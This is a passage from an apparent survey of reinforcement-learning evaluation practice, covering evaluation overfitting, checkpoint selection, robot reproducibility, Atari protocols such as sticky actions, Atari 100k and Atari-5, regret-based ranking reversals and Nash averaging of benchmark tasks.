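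The pipeline gives no learning curve either, and a precise score for one agent does little to predict the score of the next agent that the same algorithm would produce. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a study of training language models as agents, scored one trained model twice on every benchmark and compared three nearly identical training runs. It concluded that its training results were reproducible to within about two points, while reinforcement learning had improved the model by about five. If one submitted agent led another by one point, that would therefore be weak evidence that its algorithm was better, however carefully the evaluator measured the lead.

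### Evaluation overfitting

Fixed seeds make comparisons fairer, but if they are public, a team can keep adjusting its agent until it does well on exactly those seeds. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) analysed the general problem in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They define evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation without doing well on the target distribution, the range of conditions the evaluation is supposed to represent.

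Whiteson and colleagues give the extreme example of an "algorithm" for Mountain Car that contains the optimal policy from the start. It outscores every program that learns, although it learns nothing itself. They don't suggest that researchers cheat like this. Researchers usually build knowledge of the test environment into an algorithm unintentionally, by trying different learning rates and state representations and keeping what works. Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable because a simulator supplies unlimited data for this kind of tuning.

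An algorithm can specialise in its target distribution without overfitting. One designed only for helicopters doesn't need to play chess, but it overfits if it works only at the wind speed used in the test.

Whiteson and colleagues propose to draw the test environments from a distribution. They define a generalised environment as a pair

G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩

where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. In a helicopter task from the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, for example, every trial had a different, unknown wind velocity. There are two main ways to run such a test. In the open version, researchers know G and can tune on as many samples from it as they like, but not on the particular environments that the evaluator will draw. In the secret version, they receive a fixed set of tuning environments and never see G itself.

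The secret version gives better protection when G is only a rough guess at real conditions, because researchers can't tailor an agent to the guess. However, it requires a trusted third party and a secret that lasts for as long as people want to compare results. Whiteson and colleagues therefore think it suits competitions, and recommend the open version for tracking progress over years. The Max Planck Society's *Evaluation Procedure*, a guide for people submitting robot policies, describes a simple compromise. Participants test their code with the organisers' script, and the organisers then run an identical script with different goals. The Learning to Run and Pommerman competitions also relied on a third party, the organisers, who ran entrants' agents in containers.

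Whiteson and colleagues tested their proposal on tile coding, a method that divides the range of each state variable into cells. Ordinary tile coding needs that range in advance, so they wrote a version that adjusts to the values it encounters. The adjustment looks useless on a single environment, because a researcher can find the range by experiment. They therefore created randomised versions of Mountain Car and two other tasks, with noisy actions and rescaled observations. For each method, they tried 3,024 settings on 25 environments and ran the best setting on 100 new environments.

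The adaptive method clearly beat a version with one fixed range wide enough for every environment, and roughly matched a "cheater" that received the exact range each time. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive method. Their experiment shows that testing on many environments can reveal an advantage that does not appear in a single one, but also that whoever chooses the distribution strongly influences which algorithm wins.

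Their agents kept learning for 70,000 steps in each test environment, whereas a finished policy in Ahmed and colleagues' pipeline may not be able to adapt at all. In *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, Irpan (2019) describes a principle for such tests, developed with Xingyou Song: the policy must be able to observe any change the benchmark makes to the environment's dynamics. Suppose a helicopter has to tilt left in one wind and right in another. If its observations are identical in both, no policy can be right both times, and a low score is weak evidence of how well the agent learned.

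Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea of unseen tests to deep reinforcement learning. They introduced CoinRun, an environment with procedurally generated levels, so that researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others. Agents overfitted even to surprisingly large training sets, meaning that the policy itself fitted its training data too closely. Whiteson and colleagues had considered this kind of overfitting a minor concern in reinforcement learning because simulators can always produce fresh data, but that reasoning does not hold when an agent trains on a limited set of levels.

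Testing on unseen conditions can also change which algorithm looks best. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with variants meant to cope better with changed environments, and the standard versions generalised better. Such tests were rare at the time. Pineau surveyed 50 reinforcement learning papers in 2018 and found that only 10% used some form of held-out test.

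### Which checkpoint to submit

A team must choose one policy from the many that a training run produces, and its software may select one by default. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that Stable-Baselines3, a popular library, returns the last policy unless the user adds a selection step. Two other libraries, Sample Factory and RL Games, can select the policy with the best recent training episodes. Two teams that each submit "a PPO agent" may therefore have selected their policies by different rules without realising it.

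Selecting a policy by separate validation episodes usually gives a better agent than keeping the last policy. In experiments by Echevarrieta and colleagues, excluding ties, validation beat the last policy in 66% of cases where performance had declined little from its peak and in 95% of cases with a moderate decline. In the lunar-landing task, where performance hardly declined, the last policy was already a good choice. Validation added about 20% to the number of steps, so an evaluator who limits training to a million steps should say whether the 200,000 validation steps count towards the limit.

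Validation scores should not be reported as final results, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. *ChainerRL* distinguishes papers that report the best evaluation score from papers that select the best network and then evaluate it again. Submitting an agent to an outside pipeline ensures that it is evaluated again after selection, as long as the team hasn't already used the evaluator's seeds for validation.

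### Configuration files and a real robot

*A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues, 2019) extended the pipeline with configuration files. Each plain-text YAML file lists every setting of an experiment, from the robot's kinematics to the number of layers in the network. It also names the code modules for the algorithm, environment and logging, so a researcher can switch algorithms by editing the file. Lynnerup and colleagues wanted to record the settings that papers omit because the researchers forgot them or never changed the defaults.

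Lynnerup and colleagues tried this on a UR5, an industrial robot arm that had to reach random points in a plane. In an earlier study of the same task, Mahmood and colleagues had tested 30 random hyperparameter settings and reported one average return for each. Lynnerup and colleagues ran the five best settings for each of two algorithms, TRPO and PPO, ten times each, which took 300 hours of robot time.

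Nine of the ten new averages were lower than the published scores, and the order changed. Among the PPO settings, those originally ranked second and fourth swapped places. Some of the drop is to be expected after picking the five best of 30 noisy results, since some of those five were probably lucky. Lynnerup and colleagues likewise concluded that a single run does not represent the range of performance, and they did not dismiss the original study as irreproducible.

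Using a configuration file did not make runs on the physical robot repeatable. When Lynnerup and colleagues ran TRPO ten times with the same seed and settings, the first seven learning curves were similar and the last three diverged. In the manufacturer's simulator, all ten curves stayed close together, so they suspected a physical cause such as delayed sensor readings. The robot's controller also lost its connection every four runs until they began restarting the controller after each trial.

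Their code separated evaluation from training, but they scored each run by a rolling average of the returns during training, to match the earlier study. They also left out two of the original four algorithms, because collecting the scores required changes to the algorithms' code that Mahmood and colleagues could not release for legal reasons. An evaluator who only calls `act` would not need those changes.

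### Retesting published robot policies

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight II*, describe a system at XPENG Robotics that applies the same design to much larger robot policies. Each policy runs on a server that receives observations and returns actions. Every benchmark declares the format it expects, and the software checks that the policy matches before the first episode. Li and colleagues used the system to rerun released policies on six benchmarks and compared the results with published scores. Some of the success rates, in per cent, were:

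| Benchmark | Policy | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE (navigation) | JanusVLN | 60.50 | 57.26 |
| | RynnBrain-Nav | 58.60 | 57.31 |
| LIBERO (manipulation) | π0.5 | 96.85 | 96.55 |
| | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.80 | 96.90 |
| LIBERO-Plus, sensor noise | π0 | 79.0 | 18.7 |
| | OpenVLA-OFT | 78.6 | 73.8 |

JanusVLN's lead of almost two points in navigation disappeared when both policies had the same episodes, camera input and step limit. JanusVLN still did better on a measure that also rewards short routes, by 53.0 to 48.0. On LIBERO the order of the two policies reversed, but the new gap is only seven episodes out of 2,000, so they are practically tied.

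Under sensor noise, π0 ranked second of five policies by its published score but fourth in the rerun. Other evaluators obtained scores of 16–20%, and the benchmark's maintainers are investigating where the published figure came from. Meanwhile, a paper that copies that figure into its table of baselines will make π0 look about four times as successful as it was in anyone else's evaluation.

Most of the other reruns came close to the published scores, so the shared software probably doesn't distort results much. Some differences remain because each policy keeps its own code for preparing images and decoding actions. A small difference early in an episode changes what the robot sees next, and the effect can grow. The evaluator also depends on developers to supply the right policy, and Li and colleagues had to exclude StarVLA-OFT because its developers had released an incorrect checkpoint and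 no corrected one was available.

Li and colleagues also compared simulation with a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, using two versions of a movement controller called SONIC. Each version performed 25 motions three times on the robot. The standard version did better than the low-latency version on all seven measures, both in simulation and on the robot. This is encouraging, but it was an easy test of whether simulated rankings hold on the robot, because the two controllers share an architecture and the test included only motions that they had completed every time in simulation.

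## Evaluation protocols for the Atari games

Researchers have compared algorithms on the same Atari games, through the same emulator, for more than a decade. Even with the same emulator, scores depend on how often the agent acts, when an episode ends, how long training lasts and which games are included. The usual settings have changed several times, often without a change in the benchmark's name.

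### Tuning on five games and reporting on fifty

*The Arcade Learning Environment* proposed a protocol along with the software. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They then ran the tuned methods on 50 other games, drawn at random from 123 candidates. They wrote that researchers would ideally run an agent on the test games only once and not change the algorithm afterwards.

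A trial consisted of 5,000 training episodes followed by 500 scoring episodes in which the agent did not learn. The agent chose an action every fifth frame, or 12 times a second, and an episode ended when the game was over or after five minutes of play (18,000 frames). Bellemare and colleagues averaged the results of 30 trials for each game. They also scored some trivial policies for comparison. In Asterix, repeating the best single action earned 650 points, slightly more than a human beginner's 620.

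Testing on unseen games showed that DISCO, a method that tries to detect objects on the screen, was weaker than its results on the tuning games suggested. In Asterix, one of the tuning games, DISCO earned 755 points, not far behind the 860 of BASS, a simpler method that records which colours appear where. In Zaxxon, one of the test games, DISCO earned 70 points and BASS earned 2,069.

Later researchers applied the split inconsistently. Machado and colleagues found that some had tuned on the entire suite and others had tuned separately for each game. According to Castro, keeping separate games for tuning had become less common by 2025.

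### The DQN settings

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues published the DQN results that made the Atari games famous, and many of their settings became defaults.

| Setting | Choice in the 2015 DQN paper | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | Repeat each action for 4 frames | Fewer decisions, faster simulation |
| Frame pooling | Take the maximum of the last two frames | Some objects appear only on alternate frames |
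| Frame stacking | Show the agent its last 4 observations | Makes movement visible |
| Idle start | Do nothing for up to 30 moves, chosen at random | Varies the start state |
| Reward clipping | Limit training rewards to between −1 and 1 | One learning rate for all games |
| Lost life | Ends a training episode, but not a scoring episode | Teaches the agent to protect its lives |
| Training length | 200 million frames | About 38 days of play |

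Some of these settings compensate for missing information. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the agent needs several frames. Reward clipping removes information, because the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. The agent will therefore prefer two small rewards to one huge one, although the published score counts the points in full.

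Mnih and colleagues tested the policy regularly during training, kept the best one, and scored it over 30 episodes of up to five minutes. During scoring the agent took a random action 5% of the time. Machado and colleagues point out that the original results came from one training run.

Other teams soon changed the scoring rules. *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain*, a blog post by yobibyte (2017), reviewed the major papers and found that almost every one had its own procedure. Nair and colleagues started episodes from 100 positions recorded during human play. The share of random actions during scoring fell from 5% to 1% in one version of Double DQN, a variant of DQN, and to 0.1% in a later paper. The number of games rose from 49 to 57, and one team reported results on a random subset of 42. Another paper did not state how many episodes were used for scoring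 or how they started.

The choice of games could make an improvement look much larger. Double DQN's mean score was about 37% higher than DQN's, but when yobibyte removed Video Pinball, the advantage shrank to 19%.

The human reference score varies between papers. For the game Alien, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives 7,127.7, while *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) gives 6,371.3. Both use 227.8 for random play. An agent that earns 3,500 points therefore has a human-normalised score of 0.47 using the first paper's figures and 0.53 using the second's.

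### Memorised moves and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the emulator starts each game in the same state, so the same actions always produce the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of joystick moves and replaying it without using the screen, but this does not prepare it for tasks in which events vary.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every history it has tried in a tree, follows the most rewarding path found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, one visit to a branch is enough to learn its exact reward. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

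Their remedy, sticky actions, makes the emulator occasionally repeat the previous action. If the agent chooses action a, the emulator executes

Aₜ = a, with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = the previously executed action, with probability ς

where ς, the stickiness, is 0.25. The draw happens on every frame until the new action takes effect, even when the agent itself chooses only every fourth frame. The average delay is about a third of a frame, or six milliseconds. An agent that watches the screen can usually cope with this, but a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game. If the sequence changes action 100 times, the probability that every change takes effect immediately is 0.75 to the power 100, about three in ten trillion.

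Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on the five tuning games, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
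| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN in two of the five games, by a factor of about two. With them, it lost everywhere.

The older remedies were weaker than sticky actions. Beginning each game with a random number of idle moves has no effect in Freeway, and in other games it varies only the start. The game is deterministic after that, so an agent could in principle memorise a separate sequence of actions for each possible start. Starting from positions reached in human play has the same weakness and also changes what a score means, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer reach 21 points. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but it is harsh in games such as Q\*bert, where one wrong jump off the pyramid loses a life. With sticky actions, a Q\*bert agent can cancel a dangerous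 move by switching to "do nothing" before it reaches the edge.

Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions to leave the difficulty of the games unchanged for algorithms that do not memorise. They came fairly close, seeing lower scores than in earlier work for DQN and a simpler linear method in only three of 60 games (Breakout, Gopher and Pong). *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software library for reinforcement learning research, reports that sticky actions typically reduce scores but leave Rainbow ahead of DQN. Scores obtained with and without sticky actions should therefore not appear in the same table, even if the ranking of the algorithms is often the same.

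Both kinds of environment are still in use. *Environments*, the Farama Foundation's current documentation for the Atari software, describes two registered versions of each game. `PongNoFrameskip-v4` has no stickiness and no built-in frame skip, while `ALE/Pong-v5` has 25% stickiness and repeats each action for four frames. A paper that says only "Pong" could mean either version. The foundation calls v4 the most popular, even though a higher version number usually means that the old version is obsolete. It says that v5 follows the practices of Machado and colleagues, and it warns users to check the stickiness before comparing training graphs.

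### What to report from a training run

Bellemare and colleagues trained every agent for a fixed number of episodes. Machado and colleagues objected that good play often makes a game last longer, so an agent that learns quickly receives more experience from the same number of episodes. They recommended training for a fixed number of frames instead, including skipped ones. They also recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, because ending them when a life is lost gives the agent game-specific information and can harm its performance.

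They proposed reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, with no separate test phase. Mnih and colleagues instead reported the score of the best policy found during training, which hides instability. In Centipede, the linear method reached a high score early and then collapsed, while DQN learned more steadily but had a much lower best score. Comparing only their best scores would favour the linear method and leave out its collapse.

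Reporting scores at several points in training also shows when the ranking of algorithms changes. In Beam Rider, the linear method scored 1,149 to DQN's 694 after 10 million frames, but 1,851 to DQN's 4,552 after 50 million. Across all 60 games, DQN was ahead in fewer than a fifth after 10 million frames, and the two methods were comparable after 100 million.

Scores from training episodes reflect the reward an agent loses by exploring, so they suit research on continual learning better than research that aims to produce a finished controller.

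Researchers have adopted these rules selectively. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions, and ends episodes only at game over, but scores each agent by its last three separate evaluations. It notes that most research with sticky actions still gives the agent only the actions that matter in each game, which should make learning easier. *ANO* (2026) uses the v5 environments but keeps idle starts and ends training episodes when the agent loses a life, though it records a score only when all lives are gone.

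### How ordinary settings change DQN's results

Castro examined how these settings relate to the mathematical task that an algorithm is supposed to solve. Papers describe algorithms in terms of a Markov decision process. The Atari emulator has its own options, and most researchers use it through a library that adds more. Each option changes a component of the decision process, but papers rarely explain how. Readers may wrongly assume that the emulator itself is the decision process, with screens as states and joystick positions as actions.

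Castro ran DQN with different settings, using five seeds for each, and found that several ordinary choices had a large effect.

Frame skipping and stacking determine what the agent observes. Both are usually set to four, so the network receives four images, each pooled from two neighbouring frames, that together span more than a dozen frames of play. If a single screen were a complete state, the earlier images would add nothing. Castro argues that researchers should treat the games as partially observable, meaning the agent sees only part of the state, because changing the number of stacked frames alters DQN's performance so much.

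The console's joystick and button allow 18 actions, but in Phoenix several of them have the same effect, and most libraries reduce the action set to eight by default. The agent then doesn't have to discover which actions are redundant, so its score doesn't measure how well the algorithm copes with them.

Whether losing a life ends the episode affects the values an agent learns. Suppose an agent loses the first of three lives and could still earn a discounted 500 points with the other two. If the episode continues, those points count towards the value of the current state. If the episode ends, the learning algorithm treats future rewards as zero. This gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid dying, but it also makes the agent underestimate the points still available in the full game.

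This setting is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, two other popular libraries. Two researchers could therefore run "DQN on Breakout with default settings" and train on different tasks without either making a mistake. A reader could find the difference only by checking the libraries' code or documentation.

The choice of games matters too, since the ranking of DQN and Rainbow in Castro's experiments depended on the subset. Researchers often choose their own subsets. *Atari-5* points out that the first DQN paper used seven games and that the paper on A3C, another well-known algorithm, used five of those seven. A team that chooses its games after seeing some results can therefore influence which algorithm wins, even unintentionally.

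### Castro's recommendations

Castro asks authors, above all, to state explicitly how the formalism maps to the code. This means publishing the code, the library versions and all hyperparameters, and specifying the observations, actions, start states, rewards and episode endings that the agent experienced.

Castro asks authors to state the discount factors for learning (γ_train) and scoring (γ_eval). An algorithm may use any value of γ_train, or several, but γ_eval must be the same for every algorithm in a comparison. Atari scores normally use a γ_eval of 1, which can give distant rewards far more weight than a typical γ_train does. With γ_train = 0.99, a point 1,000 decisions ahead, or just over a minute of play, is worth about 0.00004 of a point during learning. An agent that ignores it loses almost nothing under its training objective but loses a full point in the published score.

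Authors should base the length of an experiment on their research question and explain the connection. Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and scoring on another, as Bellemare and colleagues did. Castro also wants authors to analyse results game by game and rely less on a single average. For example, if an algorithm improves mainly in games with rare rewards, that is evidence about how it explores, which an average over 57 games would hide.

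I think the first recommendation is the easiest to defend, since it takes little effort and makes mismatches visible, though it doesn't remove them. If one paper ends episodes at a lost life and another does not, full disclosure lets readers see that the scores are not comparable, but someone still has to rerun one of the algorithms. The advice to avoid averages is harder to follow for a reader who must choose one algorithm for a new problem. Castro answers that rankings based on averages were never reliable enough to support that choice.

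### From two hours of play to decades

The 200 million frames used in the DQN paper remain a common reference point, but Castro lists experiments of 400,000, 4 million, 40 million and 100 million frames. Some of these lengths suit the research question, but Castro suspects that most are due to computing costs and some arbitrariness. *Atari-5* reports that DeepMind's Agent57 needed about 90 billion frames per game, or more than 47 years of play.

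The shortest of these, Atari 100k, has become a benchmark of its own. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced it in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) to measure how much an agent could learn in roughly the time a person might spend with a new game. The agent may take 100,000 steps, which at four frames per step is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Papers sometimes give the length in steps and sometimes in frames, so readers can easily be wrong by a factor of four.

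Kaiser and colleagues designed the test around their own algorithm, SimPLe, which learns to predict the next screen and then trains in a simulated game built from those predictions. The limit applies only to steps in the real game, and SimPLe took about 15.2 million more in the simulated one, roughly 150 for every real step. Atari 100k therefore measures how well an algorithm uses scarce data, but not how much computation it needs. This makes sense if the data would come from a physical robot, where each step takes time and wears out parts, but less so for a task with a fast simulator.

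The 26 games are those on which either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 steps. This selection avoids a table full of zeros, but the benchmark therefore doesn't measure a new algorithm's progress on games where both did no better than random play.

A lead at 100,000 steps may not last. SimPLe's advantage over PPO had disappeared by 500,000 steps. Kaiser and colleagues report that algorithms that learn a model of the environment commonly learn faster at first but reach a lower final level than those that do not. SimPLe's early lead over Rainbow also depended on how Rainbow was tuned. Castro cites BBF, a later algorithm, as a better example because its developers trained it beyond the 100,000-step limit to check that it kept improving.

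### Five games instead of 57

Long experiments on the full suite are too expensive for most laboratories. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter estimate that one run of Rainbow on all 57 games takes 13,680 GPU hours and would cost about $36,000 at standard cloud prices, while one run of Agent57 would cost about $110,000. Of the 17 algorithms with complete results on a public leaderboard, only one came from outside Google or DeepMind.

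Aitchison and colleagues looked for a small set of games that could replace the full suite. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms, put the human-normalised scores on a logarithmic scale, and tried every combination of five games, about four million. For each combination, they fitted a linear regression to predict an algorithm's median over the full suite from its five scores. The best combination was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Its predictions were typically within about 10% of the true median.

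Careful selection made a large difference. The seven games in the first DQN paper gave an error of about 39%, while Name This Game alone gave 27%. Aitchison and colleagues also chose three separate games for tuning (Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge), which restores the split between tuning and test games and requires little enough computation for a small laboratory.

No subset of games can preserve every ranking, because two algorithms that tie on the five chosen games get the same subset score even if they differ on a sixth. Aitchison and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that if no game has a negative weight, an algorithm that does at least as well as another on every game will never receive a lower subset score. This guarantee is limited because few algorithms beat a serious rival on every game.

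They tested the subset on a paper that had not contributed to the regression, which compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Median over the full suite (% of human) | Atari-5 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 109 | 96 |
| IQN | 129 | 95 |
| C2D | 133 | 111 |
| Rainbow | 147 | 118 |

The estimates were 19% too low on average, perhaps because the paper used different environment settings. The paper's main result held, since its new algorithm, C2D, still beat C51 and IQN and lost to Rainbow. But IQN went from 20 points ahead of C51 to one point behind. Atari-5 is therefore useful for deciding which ideas to test in full, but a small difference on it isn't enough to show which algorithm is better. Aitchison and colleagues advise against comparing Atari-5 estimates with true medians from other papers.

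The regression also depends on the algorithms and rules in use when it was fitted. It predicts scores poorly on games that require difficult exploration, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those separately. They also warn against using the regression when the episode limit changes. Most algorithms in their data had a limit of 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. In Demon Attack, an agent does better by taking risks to score quickly when the limit is short, but by staying alive when it is long.

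### Whether the games are saturated

Many researchers consider the Atari suite saturated, meaning that algorithms already score so high that we learn little from further gains. The results support this view, since MuZero and Agent57 have median scores of about 20 times the human reference, and BBF reached superhuman performance even within the limit of Atari 100k. A decade of public scores on the same games has also given researchers ample opportunity to fit their algorithms to the suite.

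Castro argues that the Atari games remain a good place to study how and why algorithms work. Castro accepts that the suite may have outlived its usefulness if the only goal is to play the games well, but says that was never the purpose of the research. Reviewers know the games well, the games differ widely in difficulty and in how often they give rewards, and no reinforcement learning researcher designed them. An experiment on what happens when the agent sees fewer frames can be informative even if every version of the agent beats a human.

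This is a good argument for keeping the games, but accepting it means giving up much of their use for ranking algorithms. Familiarity with the games helps reviewers judge an experiment, but it also comes from years of tuning on the same tasks, and Castro warns about overfitting to academic benchmarks. A high average on the standard games is now weak evidence that an algorithm will do well elsewhere.

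Variations on the games can restore some of the difficulty. Machado and colleagues added the console's original game modes and difficulty switches to the software. The Farama Foundation lists 16 modes and two difficulty levels for Space Invaders, so researchers could train an agent on some of the game's 32 versions and test it on the others. Other extensions hide part of the screen, add players or replace the discrete joystick positions with continuous ones.

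*AtariBench* (2026) uses the games to test vision-language models, which take in images and text. It found that when play continued until game over, a model's score depended heavily on whether the prompt led it to chase points or avoid danger. In 30 attempts at Demon Attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 70 points with a standard deviation of 36. *AtariBench* switched to a fixed 30 seconds of play, which reduced the variation between runs. Its Demon Attack scores are therefore not comparable with those of DQN.

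## What theory says about rankings and weights

Which algorithm comes first on Atari can depend on how long the agents train and how much each game counts, and mathematical results show how either choice can change a ranking. Other researchers avoid relying on rankings alone by building environments around an optimal policy chosen in advance, so they can measure how far each algorithm falls short of the best possible score.

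### Rankings at different data budgets

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, objects to the obvious way of choosing baselines for a new algorithm on the short Atari 100k benchmark, which is to take whatever does best after 200 million frames. The objection is that this assumes a ranking at one data budget carries over to another.

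The argument rests on regret, which is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the optimal policy, summed over all episodes. Korkmaz starts from a 2020 theorem by Zanette and colleagues about linear models, in which the agent estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of d features. The approximation error I (the "inherent Bellman error") measures how poorly such sums can represent the values the agent needs. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, an algorithm exists whose regret after K episodes is at most about

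d√K + √d · I · K

The first term is the loss from having to learn the weights. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks. The second term is the loss from using an inaccurate model, and more data cannot reduce it.

Suppose a large model has 100 features and an error of 0.001, and a small one has 25 features and an error of 0.02.

| Episodes | Bound for the large model | Bound for the small model |
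|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 + 100 = 10,100 | 2,500 + 1,000 = 3,500 |
| 100 million | 1 million + 1 million = 2 million | 0.25 million + 10 million = 10.25 million |

The small model has the better bound until about 690,000 episodes, and the large model has it from then on.

Korkmaz proves a general version of this reversal. For a large model of any size, some smaller, less accurate model has better guarantees below one number of episodes and worse guarantees above a second, higher number. If the large model has 100 features, one choice of the constants in the proof gives a small model with about 32 features and an error of 0.018, close to the example above. With these constants, the two thresholds are 100,000 and 100 million episodes.

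The theorem undermines the assumption that rankings always carry over, but it does not show how often they change or compare two models on the same task. Its low-data half shows that some algorithm has low regret on every task in the small model's class, while every algorithm has higher regret on at least one task in the large model's class. Tasks in both classes have the same transitions, but the hardest task for the large model need not be in the small model's class. Korkmaz concludes that performance with abundant data gives no relevant information about performance with scarce data, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

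The proof also doesn't cover small numbers of episodes. The theorem is stated for any number below 100,000, but the lower bound in the proof applies only once the number reaches about d², which is 10,000 for the large model here.

Korkmaz connects the theory to Atari by treating "distributional" algorithms as the larger models. C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn a distribution of possible returns for each action, whereas DQN learns only the mean. Learning a distribution over k possible values to within an error of ε takes about k/ε² samples. C51 uses 51 values, so an error of 0.1 would require roughly 5,100 samples for a single state and action. Korkmaz proves that an error of ε can reverse the order of two actions whose means differ by ε. However, these agents usually choose actions by their means, and an agent can estimate a mean well while getting the shape of the distribution wrong. The argument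 therefore gives a reason why distributional algorithms might learn slowly, but does not prove that they must.

Korkmaz then trained seven algorithms on Atari 100k. One was the dueling network from 2016, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. The human-normalised scores were:

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
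| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

Distributional algorithms were the strongest at 200 million frames, and Korkmaz's own runs at that budget confirmed that the ranking does not hold when data is scarce. There, the dueling network had more than twice the median of any other algorithm, but Double DQN and C51 had slightly higher means, so its lead depends on the summary statistic. IQN's poor result is more robust, since it came second to last on all three measures.

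Tuning may explain part of the dueling network's advantage. Korkmaz ran every baseline with the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper. DrQ adds data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) to a dueling network, so those settings may suit a dueling network better than they suit C51 or IQN.

DrQ's results show how much the choice of baseline matters. Its original paper reported a gain of 82% over DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to scarce data, but did not compare DrQ with the plain dueling network. Korkmaz found that DrQ's published score was only 11% above that network's, and that the network did 15% better than a re-implementation of DrQ evaluated by Agarwal and colleagues. Korkmaz therefore asks researchers to compare any extension with the algorithm it extends. This is good advice even if little about deep networks follows from the theorem, because a comparison with DER cannot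 separate the effect of data augmentation from the other differences between the two algorithms.

### Weighting tasks with a game

Even with a fixed data budget, a ranking depends on how much each task counts. Suppose two algorithms have these normalised scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

A wins on the plain average. If someone adds a near-copy of task 2 to the suite, A's average falls to 0.60 and B's rises to 0.63, so B wins although nobody has learned anything new about either algorithm. Benchmark suites often contain several tasks that test much the same skill.

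Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed to set the weights by solving a two-player game. One player chooses an algorithm and tries to get a high score, while the other chooses a task and tries to keep the score low. Both may choose at random, with probabilities p for the algorithms and q for the tasks. If Sᵢⱼ is the score of algorithm i on task j, the players solve

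max over p, min over q: Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ Sᵢⱼ

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The task player's probabilities become the benchmark's weights.

In the example, let q be the weight on task 1. A's weighted score is then 0.4 + 0.6q and B's is 0.8 − 0.5q. The two scores are equal at q = 4/11, where both are about 0.62. If q is higher, the first player can score more than this by choosing A, and if q is lower, by choosing B. The task player therefore does best by putting 4/11 of the weight on task 1 and 7/11 on task 2.

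Copying task 2 no longer matters, because the two copies share the weight of 7/11. There can be several equilibria, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probabilities most evenly. They call the method Nash averaging and prove that redundant copies of a task or an algorithm do not affect its results. Researchers can therefore include every available task without worrying that near-duplicates will favour a particular algorithm. As Jordan and colleagues put it in *Position*, no algorithm can come first solely because of the choice of weights.

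A drawback is that the method often fails to identify a single winner. A and B now tie, as do all algorithms that the first player chooses with positive probability at equilibrium. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published Atari results for 20 agents on 54 games, counting human play as one of the agents, humans tied with the best algorithms. They concluded that claims of better-than-human performance came from a suite skewed towards games that suit current algorithms. This is a useful warning about averages, but the tie does not mean that humans and algorithms play equally well on a typical game. The task player chooses games that expose weaknesses, and humans do far better than most algorithms on some games.

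The weights also depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Suppose a third algorithm, D, scores 0.2 on task 1 and 1.0 on task 2. The weight on task 1 rises from 4/11 to 3/7, A and D tie at 0.66, and B drops to 0.59. A now leads B, although neither algorithm's task scores have changed. Balduzzi and colleagues also show that a tiny change in the scores can make the equilibrium probabilities jump, which is a problem when the scores come from a few noisy runs.

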